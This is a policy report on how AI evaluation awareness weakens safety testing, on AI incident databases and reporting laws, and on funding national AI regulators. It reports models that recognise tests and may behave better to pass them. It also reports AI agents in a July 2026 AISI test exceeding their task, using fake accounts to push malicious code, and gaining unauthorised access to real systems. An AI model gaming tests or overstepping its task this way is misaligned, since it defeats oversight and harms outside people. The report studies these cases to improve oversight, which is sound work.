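In December 2026, UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of these properties were weakening faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

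A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on Mythos 5.2's choices by using interpretability tools to look for signs inside the model. A judging model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how the behaviour changed or by how much. A model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

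Chinese models have this problem too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

More suppliers can't solve this if models recognise all their tests. In an example using the earlier formula, a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models that don't recognise it. If half of all dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 45 percent of dangerous models, and a model that passes still has a 12 percent chance of being dangerous. If every institute in the world ran its own equally recognisable test, together they would catch all the dangerous models that don't recognise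 the tests and none of those that do. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous would fall only from 12 to 11 percent.

Better tests would help more. After the July 2025 exercise, the network recommended realistic tasks and tools, partly so that models would be less likely to realise they were in a simulation. Testers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work. Apollo's pilot includes looking for subversion attempts during OpenAI's internal use of its own models, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. The records of that use belong to the developer, so this comparison also depends on the developer granting access.

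## Do AI incident databases need to be global?

Tests miss some faults, which people discover only when a model is in use or when a test itself goes wrong. Governments, researchers and volunteers therefore keep records of AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. An incident in one country can be a warning to many others, which is the main reason to share these records. But one company or laboratory usually holds the evidence, and often only a government can force it to hand that evidence over.

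### From an incident to a lesson

On 28 July 2026, security staff at Britain's AISI noticed unusual data leaving a system on which colleagues were testing models' hacking abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they stopped the tests within an hour and found that AI agents had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as was common in such tests, so the incident is weak evidence about how released models behave.

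| Step | What happened | When it needs a national authority |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | AISI's staff noticed the unusual data | Seldom, because whoever runs the system has the signals |
| Report | AISI told GitHub, the platform involved, and then the public | When someone would rather keep quiet |
| Investigation | AISI and Anthropic each analysed what the model had done | When the owner of the records refuses to share them |
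| Classification | AISI grouped 19 actions into a few connected behaviours | Never, though registries need common definitions |
| Pooling | AISI linked the incident to others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | Never, though it takes records from several places |
| Lesson | AISI tightened its controls and tested another company's model | When the lesson has to bind people who would ignore it |

AISI was running the test, not acting as a regulator, and everyone involved cooperated. A legal authority would have mattered much more if a company had found the same thing in its own laboratory and kept it secret.

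A global body can help least with detecting incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company disclosed three of them on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, and then searched 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. Nobody outside the company could have found these cases, so no shared database could have included them any earlier. Automatic monitoring inside companies also has gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents.

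The number of incidents a database records depends on how it classifies them. AISI counted 19 actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43, because it covers only Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the tenth run involved an OpenAI model. These figures are consistent, but different registries could record the episode as one incident, 10 or 19. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, along with how to count a fault in one model that harms people in many separate places.

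### What pooling adds

A single failure may be a fluke, whereas a second one like it suggests a fault that somebody should look for. Suppose a particular kind of failure happens once a year on average worldwide, and each case is equally likely to reach any of ten separate registries. If the cases are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of *λ* cases a year, the chance of none is *e*^(−*λ*) and the chance of exactly one is *λe*^(−*λ*), so:

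$$P(\text{two or more}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

A pooled record has *λ* = 1, while each separate registry has *λ* = 0.1.

$$\text{pooled: } 1 - 2e^{-1} \approx 26.4\%$$

$$\text{one registry: } 1 - 1.1\,e^{-0.1} \approx 0.47\%$$

$$\text{any of the ten: } 1 - \left(1.1\,e^{-0.1}\right)^{10} \approx 4.6\%$$

Pooling therefore makes it nearly six times as likely that somebody sees the failure twice within a year. Over three years, the chance is 80 percent with a pooled record and 31 percent with separate ones.

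Pooling helps less if most cases reach one registry. A registry that receives four-fifths of them has a 19 percent chance of receiving at least two in a year, not far below the pooled 26 percent. California may be close to this position for faults that appear inside frontier companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. The case for pooling is stronger for a fault in hospital software that fifty countries use.

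Missing reports do more damage than separate registries. If the pooled record receives only 30 percent of cases, the chance that it records two in a year is 3.7 percent, which is lower than with ten separate registries that receive every case. The drop is this large because a repeat is visible only if both cases are reported. A government with money for one improvement might do better to get more companies to report than to merge its database with its neighbours'.

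Inconsistent labels also reduce the benefit. If registries file the same failure under two headings equally often, the chance that a repeat appears under either heading is 17 percent.

Some incidents are worth acting on the first time they happen. AISI, for example, changed its testing methods after a single incident. Pooling incident reports is most useful for faults that look minor or accidental when seen individually.

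### What the public databases hold

The two best-known public databases both depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database records alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, mostly from news reports that members of the public submit and editors check. Atherton (2026), writing for the database, reports that it added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up to number 1618, some from recent reporting and some from older reporting. The batch included a cluster of reports from Kosovo because the editors sometimes collect systematically on one subject. Anyone who treated the batch as a sample of where AI does harm would badly overestimate Kosovo's share.

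The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs a monitor that automatically processes news articles. It lists both incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The OECD put the total at about 19,565 in December 2026, up from about 18,935 in November. That is roughly twelve times the size of the AI Incident Database, but much of the difference probably comes from automation and from what counts as an entry. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to attract more attention.

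The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria and lets countries adapt their responses to their own laws. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), which reviewed reporting systems in 2025, the framework had no public submission form, but some countries, including the Netherlands, were using it to share information internally.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | OECD reporting framework |
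|---|---|---|---|
| Source | News reports and public submissions, with human editors | News articles, with automatic processing | Whoever fills in the form |
| Coverage | Harm and near harm | Harm, and separately hazards | Whatever a country chooses to report |
| Size | Numbered up to 1618 in July 2026 | About 19,565 in December 2026 | No public collection |
| Main weakness | Editors' projects and delays affect the count | Press attention affects the count | Nothing obliges anyone to use it |

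Adding the two databases together would count many incidents twice, since *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that their sources probably overlap substantially. It also concludes that even a database that counts some incidents twice is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported.

A lower bound on the number of incidents is not enough to measure a trend. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. More people were also using AI, and more journalists were writing about it, so the rise doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to each user.

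Records based on press reports are weakest on information that companies have but journalists lack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data about their own systems, while the public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered.

### Three reporting laws

Governments can fill this gap by requiring companies to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare the rules in California, New York and the European Union. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems. Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, report under a different article, quoted in act legal's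 *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious damage to property |
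| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | For high-risk systems, 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm; for general-purpose models, "without undue delay" |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state's Department of Financial Services | The national authority where the incident occurred, or the EU's AI Office |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline, though deadlines get most of the attention. Probably none of these laws would have required anyone to report the July incident, even if it had happened on their territory. The European definition requires actual harm, and AISI found none. California's definition covers one kind of event that need not cause harm, in which a model deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.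 The July incident probably doesn't qualify because the agents deceived strangers rather than their developer.

Commentators also disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident involving Hugging Face, which the company did report to the European authorities. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report but may not require one for future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it. If specialists can't agree about such a prominent incident, a less cooperative company could easily find a reason not to report one.

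The case for requiring reports of near misses is therefore strong. Aviation regulators already collect them. Sidhu and colleagues report that Dixon and Frase want compulsory reports to cover every incident and near miss, whatever its severity. Officials would then have far more to read. If each report takes an official two hours, 50 serious incidents a year are a few weeks' work, while 10,000 near misses would occupy about a dozen full-time staff. A narrower rule could cover only near misses in which a model took serious unauthorised action against real people or systems. This would include the July incident without including every wrong answer from a chatbot.

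The European rules come closest to a working international system. A company reports to the country where the incident occurred, and that country must immediately notify the European Commission, so 27 national registries feed one central record. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, since the July 2026 amendments, some companies report directly to the AI Office instead, including those whose product runs on their own general-purpose model. The amendments did not postpone Article 73, which requires these reports, but they did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so companies will probably file few reports under it before December 2027.

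A regulator, unlike a database, can also question companies about incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

### What can cross a border

California collects AI incident reports that hardly anyone outside the state will see. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain them through records requests. They go to the governor and members of the legislature, perhaps without the passages that companies call trade secrets. Every January from 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must issue a summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which the law firm Fisher Phillips says will be anonymised.

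There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A description of how a model broke into a system may help someone else do the same. Users' conversations contain personal details, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even after organisations had disguised or aggregated it. Companies may also report incidents more candidly if competitors can't read the reports.

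An anonymous annual summary is of little use to other countries. Suppose California reports that a developer lost control of a model in the spring, and Japan has a similar case on file. Japanese officials can't tell from the summary whether this is the same event, and so shouldn't be counted twice, or a worrying repeat. The summary may also arrive months too late for them to act.

As with jailbreaks, the useful part of a report can often be shared without the dangerous part. Other testers needed to know in August that agents with open internet access might target real people, and AISI could warn them without revealing anything that would help an attacker. It published its account a week after discovering the incident, well within the 15 days California allows for reporting. When the details are too sensitive to publish, a trusted outsider can examine them. Anthropic gave METR confidential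 access so that it could investigate the company's four incidents.

Publishing also let researchers check other companies' models for the same problem. AISI built a simulation of such incidents and used it to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later found similar problems in models from several providers, although they were worst in Mythos 5. An anonymous entry in California's annual summary would have been very unlikely to lead to this work.

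### One database or several linked ones?

With a single global database, everyone would use the same form, nobody would have to match entries across registries, and a country too poor to run its own database would have somewhere to send reports.

The main problem with a global database is that governments would not supply the reports. California could not simply forward reports that its law keeps confidential, and neither the United States nor China is likely to send details of its companies' security failures to a body in which the other has a vote. The database might then contain little more than what the press has already reported. If governments did supply the reports, the database would hold detailed accounts of how AI systems break into other systems, all in one place, which would make it an obvious target for thieves.

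Linked registries avoid much of this, because spotting a repeat takes very little information. The calculation above uses only the number of cases of each kind. Each country could keep its full reports at home and share a short entry with an identifier, the date, the model's version, the kind of failure and whether anyone was harmed. If two entries match, the two regulators can discuss the details. Software security has a similar system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which gives each publicly known flaw its own number so that companies and governments with separate databases can tell when they are referring to the same flaw.

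The registries would still need a common format, and shared definitions matter most for that. Ten registries with different forms need 45 translations, one for each pair, but only ten if each translates into a common format. Current forms differ widely. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's template mainly covers a product's registration and version numbers, while the OECD's framework covers how people were using the system and how much autonomy it had. The Commission's "end date" could mean either the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped.

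Some parts of the record should not be uniform. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause trouble because they determine legal duties, but that several classification schemes can usefully coexist. The record should also keep competing explanations separate. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training may have reduced the problem, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested. A database with a single field for the cause would have forced an editor to choose between these explanations, even though what testers should do next depends heavily on which is right.

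Separate registries also make it possible to estimate how much everyone is missing. Suppose a government registry holds 40 incidents and a press database holds 30, and 12 appear in both. The press database has then caught 12 of the government's 40, or 30 percent. If it catches the same share of all incidents, the total is:

$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

The two registries hold 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 are in neither. The true number is probably higher, because widely publicized incidents are likely to reach both registries and little-noticed ones are likely to reach neither. Merging the sources into one list without recording where each entry came from would make the estimate impossible. The need for separate sources is also a reason to keep the press databases going after compulsory reporting begins. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026)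 recommends that governments support independent databases to check what companies report. A regulator can then ask a company about an incident that appears in the newspapers but not in the official registry.

Linking the registries leaves a free-rider problem, since a country could read everyone else's entries and contribute none. The registries could publish only counts and reserve the fuller entries for contributors, making those entries a club good. That would exclude some countries with nothing to contribute, so a country without a registry should be able to send its cases to a shared one and get the same access.

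The OECD's framework is the obvious starting point for the format, and the European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that it seeks to align its own incident monitoring with the framework wherever possible. Chinese regulators could adopt the format even though China does not belong to the OECD. Chinese companies make many of the models that people in other countries download, and the regulators could share entries about those models while keeping the rest of their records in China.

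## Who should supply and pay for national regulatory capacity?

National regulatory capacity is the staff, legal powers, money and technical access that a state needs to oversee AI. An incident record helps a country only if someone there can understand the entries and act on them. Only a country's own lawmakers can give its inspectors the right to demand a company's documents, but people in other countries are also safer when those inspectors find a dangerous fault.

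Therefore, even if only a country's government can supply its regulator, that government may not be the only one that should pay for it. Whether foreigners should contribute depends on what the regulator lacks and on whom its failures would hurt.

### What outsiders can lend

| Part of capacity | What outsiders can lend | What they cannot lend |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | A draft law and lawyers to adapt it | The vote that passes the law |
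| Skilled staff | Training and visiting experts | People who will stay |
| Computing resources | Time on a shared cluster | Hardly anything, while relations are good |
| Access to developers | Findings from the developer's home country | A right to enter a laboratory abroad |
| Ability to act on findings | Evidence and political support | The decision to ban or disconnect a product |

Computing power is the easiest part to lend. In November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua reports that participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country a basic amount of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models. With time on such a pool, a regulator in Barbados could test a model that anyone can download, but it still couldn't make a company in California answer its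 questions. The co-chairs of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, concluded that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Outsiders can lend staff too, but the benefit may not last. If a donor trains ten testers and a quarter of those remaining leave each year for better-paid jobs, only about four will be left after three years. The results of training are also hard to judge. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the UN secretary-general, praises a German programme that teaches officials about AI governance. Over 87 percent of its graduates reportedly "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". But a government that sends officials on such a course was probably planning a strategy anyway, and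 a country can have a strategy without a regulator.

### How national bodies compare

The leading national bodies differ more in what the law lets them do than in what their staff know how to do.

| | Access to models | Power to stop one |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | By agreement with developers | AISI has none |
| United States | By agreement with five developers | No federal licensing law |
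| European Union | The Commission can demand access under the AI Act | It can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine one that refuses |
| China | Developers have to register generative models | Officials can refuse registration |
| Singapore | Joint tests with other institutes | None over foreign developers, only over use at home |
| Kenya | Joint tests with other institutes | None over foreign developers, only over use at home |

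A ranking by budget would not show which countries have access to frontier models or power over their developers. A larger budget, for example, would not have got AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Singapore and Kenya, which have no frontier developers, have shown useful technical skill in the network's joint tests but have no power over the companies whose models they test.

Regulatory powers are also of little use without staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a proposed requirement to assess every frontier model before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would need enough people and tools to keep up with every release.

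The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each releases four important models a year, and ten people need six weeks to assess each model, the assessments would take 1,200 person-weeks a year, or about 27 people working 45 weeks each. At $500,000 per person a year, including equipment, that would cost $13.5 million. The real figure could easily be several times higher, because releases bunch together and three models in the same month would need 30 people at once. Even so, any state that hosts frontier developers can afford it. Such a state is more likely to lack the law that puts those people to work, or salaries high enough to keep them.

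### What the United States still lacks

American states have moved ahead of Congress. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. A yearly audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it is a slow way to catch a dangerous model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace a company could release several more versions before an auditor examined a dangerous one.

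*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that Congress was considering as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws such as Illinois's.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
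|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main rule | Models have to meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The bills show that federal law doesn't yet give the government a right to examine a model, a standard to judge it by or a general power to stop it. The government may have some of this in practice. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. But a practice without a basis in law can end when the administration changes its mind, so foreign governments can't rely on it.

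The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, which means July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, so for over a year the government could stop a model without the evaluators who are supposed to judge when that is necessary.

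The bills also differ on who should do the testing, which affects who pays. Using independent organisations could spare the government from hiring dozens of specialists, but the Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five laboratories to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can later replace a strict one with a more lenient one. The government could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself and charging developers a fee, so that developers still pay, as they should, for checks on their own dangerous products.

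A cheaper approach is to require developers to publish their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on this requirement. One official can check that a framework is on a company's website, but finding out whether the company follows it takes the kind of staff and access that the bills would provide.

Politics could weaken any of the bills. In July, two Republicans presented a version of the FRONTIER Act that aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state rules in place, and Jay Obernolte, the bill's former Republican co-leader, has not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer.

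### Capacity where people build AI and where they use it

A team of inspectors in Barbados would do almost nothing to stop a model escaping from a laboratory in San Francisco. The states that host frontier developers have to prevent such catastrophes, and they can pay for their own inspectors.

Every country needs some capacity to deal with the AI its people use. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel found models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A tester in San Francisco is unlikely to notice that a medical chatbot gives bad advice in Bajan. Finding such faults requires people who know the language and the local clinics, but probably not much computing power.

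Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants countries like hers to have legal powers as well. At the summit, she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She would make the switch a condition of sale.

A small state could get the kill switch by contract, without a team of engineers. But it would work only on models that a company runs on its own computers, because nobody can switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. It also wouldn't stop an agent that attacks from abroad. Disconnecting a model would hurt every hospital and office that relied on it, so the government would need somebody who could tell a real emergency from a false alarm. Mottley also argued that a country unable to understand or regulate AI systems cannot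 protect its people (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*).

Local capacity can still produce some benefits abroad. Suppose a tester costs a country $100,000 a year and prevents $70,000 of fraud at home. She also prevents $80,000 of fraud in neighbouring countries that use the same model, because its developer corrects the faults she finds. Her government won't hire her for the domestic benefit alone, although her work is worth $150,000 in total. The neighbours would have to pay at least $30,000 of her salary and should be willing to pay up to $80,000. If she prevented $120,000 of fraud at home, her government would have enough reason to pay her full salary. A very poor country might still lack the money, but then the case for helping is the ordinary case for development aid.

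### Paying for the weakest contributor

The case for foreign funding is strongest when everyone's safety depends on the least careful country. This can be true of misuse, since an attacker may look for the country whose authorities are least able to detect it.

Consider again the three countries with $20 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion at stake in a disaster. Under the weakest-link rule, the chance of avoiding it is 1 − *e*^(−*F*), where *F* is the smallest of their efforts, and each unit of effort costs $1 billion. The country with only $2 billion at stake stops at 50 percent. But suppose that the other two pay a share *s* of its costs. It will then continue until one more unit of effort is worth only what it still has to pay:

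$$2e^{-F} = 1 - s$$

If *s* is 75 percent, the chance of avoiding the disaster rises to 87.5 percent, which is also the highest level the middle country, with $8 billion at stake, would choose. The grant costs about $1.56 billion. Leaving out the cost of the grant, the country with the most at stake gains about $6.1 billion and the middle country about $1.6 billion, after each pays for its own extra effort. Either could pay for the whole grant and still come out ahead, the middle country by only about $50 million, but each would much rather the other paid.

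More donors can make this worse. Suppose *n* donors would each gain *B* if at least one of them paid a cost *C*, and they decide without consulting one another. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. A donor that pays gets *B* − *C*, and one that waits gets *B* unless everyone else waits too. If all the donors choose at random with the same probability, they must be indifferent between paying and waiting, which gives:

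$$P(\text{nobody pays}) = \left(\frac{C}{B}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

When the cost is a third of the benefit, the chance that nobody pays is 11 percent with two donors and 30 percent with ten. Governments talk to one another, which should help. Scott Barrett, in the volume by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, writes that differences among countries also make public goods easier to supply. In the example with three countries, the one with $20 billion at stake is the obvious one to pay.

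If donors promise to fill whatever funding gap remains, the poorest country has a reason to contribute less. A grant that covers 75 percent of spending avoids this, because the country loses three dollars of help for every dollar of its own that it withholds.

Grants can't solve the problem when the weakest contributor is rich. The United States and China host most frontier development, and neither needs foreign money to hire inspectors. If either has weak oversight, that is a political choice. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). To change that choice, other countries have to offer or threaten something other than aid. For example, French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a message to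 the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

### What the UN has asked for

The UN has so far treated capacity mainly as a development issue. In 2024 its advisory body on AI proposed a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The secretary-general's 2025 report on financing sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Countries in the lowest tier have hardly any experts, computing power or data. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

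The report proposed starting the fund with $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to move a group of countries out of the lowest tier in two to four years. UN India reports that António Guterres said in New Delhi in February 2026, "Our target is $3 billion," and called this less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue.

The sum is modest when spread across countries. The UN counts 92 of its members as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states. Split equally among them, $1 billion would give each country about $11 million, and $3 billion about $33 million. That money would have to cover computing, data, skills and models as well as government. If a tenth of it went to regulators, those in each country would receive about $1.1 million to $3.3 million over the whole period.

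| | What the UN asked for or did |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Guterres proposed a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion |
| February 2026 | He set a target of $3 billion |
| July 2026 | He promised recommendations for the fund soon |
| November 2026 | He repeated the proposal in Bridgetown |

Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports the July promise. In the UN's own progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, the milestone marked complete is the submission of the 2025 report. The Bridgetown summit urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South, but Xinhua's account includes no pledge to the fund. Even so, 135 leaders raised worries about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*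 (2026).

Guterres's report offers ways to raise money without relying only on governments. For example, technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower. The report's precedent is a charge on airline tickets, which has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take more than 20 years. Voluntary donations also have their own free-rider problem, since each platform could leave the giving to its competitors.

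Another option is to borrow against future aid. Donor governments made legally binding pledges of 10 to 20 years to the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the World Bank sold bonds against them. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Getting money quickly would be valuable for AI too, but the bonds only bring forward money that donors have already pledged.

Guterres suggested making the fund temporary, with an exit strategy once it had met its goals. That design suits computing equipment better than regulators. A country can use a computing cluster for some years after the donors leave, but it has to pay its inspectors every month. The fund could therefore train a regulator's first staff and then leave the government unable to keep them, unless the government agreed at the start to take over their salaries.

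### Whose priorities would the aid serve?

Poor countries have reason to suspect that donors will pay for what protects donors. Barrett gives the example that companies developed effective vaccines for diseases that threaten the whole world, but not for diseases that threaten only the poorest countries, because vaccines for the latter don't directly benefit rich countries. By the same logic, donors might pay for an office in Nairobi that watches for AI-assisted bioweapons before they pay anyone to test loan software in Kiswahili.

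Developing countries ask for something rather different. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, put control over national data first in its list for the Global Dialogue, followed by finance for AI infrastructure and then partnerships among developing countries. Kanni Wignaraja, the UN Development Programme's director for Asia and the Pacific, has a similar concern about the region's successes with AI, calling them "wins within a system the Pacific did not design" (quoted by Inter Press Service). In Kiribati, for instance, AI monitoring of fisheries helped the government recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing.

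Helping a country regulate AI can benefit both that country and others, because officials who learn to investigate a fraud in Kiswahili can use much of the same skill to investigate a cyberattack on another country. Pierre Jacquet and Sarah Marniesse, in the Task Force's volume, likewise find that development and the supply of global public goods often go together. Guterres's report also proposes "national ownership" and grants that respond to demand. It takes as a model the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Recipient countries design the fund's programmes, and independent experts review them.

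Control of the AI fund would matter more than its principles. Under Guterres's proposal, donors would sit on the steering committee with UN bodies and recipients' representatives. Barrett describes the tension such arrangements create in UN peacekeeping, where the Security Council's permanent members choose the missions and pay most of the cost. The more they ask others to share that cost, the more say those others want in the decisions.

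Separate budgets would make it easier to account honestly for the two purposes. Rich countries could pay for work that mainly protects the world, such as watching for dangerous misuse, out of their own security budgets. Aid budgets could then fund what the recipients choose, even if that is fisheries rather than AI regulation. Without the separation, a donor can count funding for a single office as both development aid and a contribution to global safety, and the recipient may get less of the help it asked for.

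### Shared regulators for small states

A country of 100,000 people will struggle to keep a team of AI testers busy. If a team of eight costs $1.2 million a year, ten small states sharing it would pay $120,000 each. They might also get better staff, since a specialist is more likely to take a job with seven colleagues than to work alone in a ministry. Neighbours often share languages and banks, so a fault that one finds in an AI system is likely to matter to the rest.

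A regional team would also give small states more weight with developers. A company can easily ignore one island that asks for a kill switch, but would find it harder to ignore ten that put the same clause in their contracts. Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, has asked for small island states to take part in global AI initiatives from the outset, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). Taking part would be more practical if they could send one well-prepared delegation. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue had never joined a discussion on AI before.

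A regional body's weakness is its limited authority. It can test a model and recommend a ban, but each government still has to impose the ban unless all of them have given up that power by treaty. Small states sometimes do give up such powers, as the eight Caribbean economies that share a central bank have done. But they had already shared institutions for decades, and a new AI body would probably have to start as an adviser.

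Regional arrangements also leave some countries out. In 2025, a summit on AI in Africa announced a $60 billion fund for the continent. According to Guterres's report, even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the funds announced so far. Several of the announcements also did not identify the source of the money. A global fund could focus on regions without a rich sponsor and pay for shared teams there, which would cost far less than a separate regulator in every country.

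Macron went beyond shared testing when he told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and language models and be able to scrutinise the systems it uses. For small states, scrutiny is the cheapest of the three and the most urgent. A Caribbean team can find out whether an existing frontier model gives dangerous answers in Haitian Creole without building one of its own.
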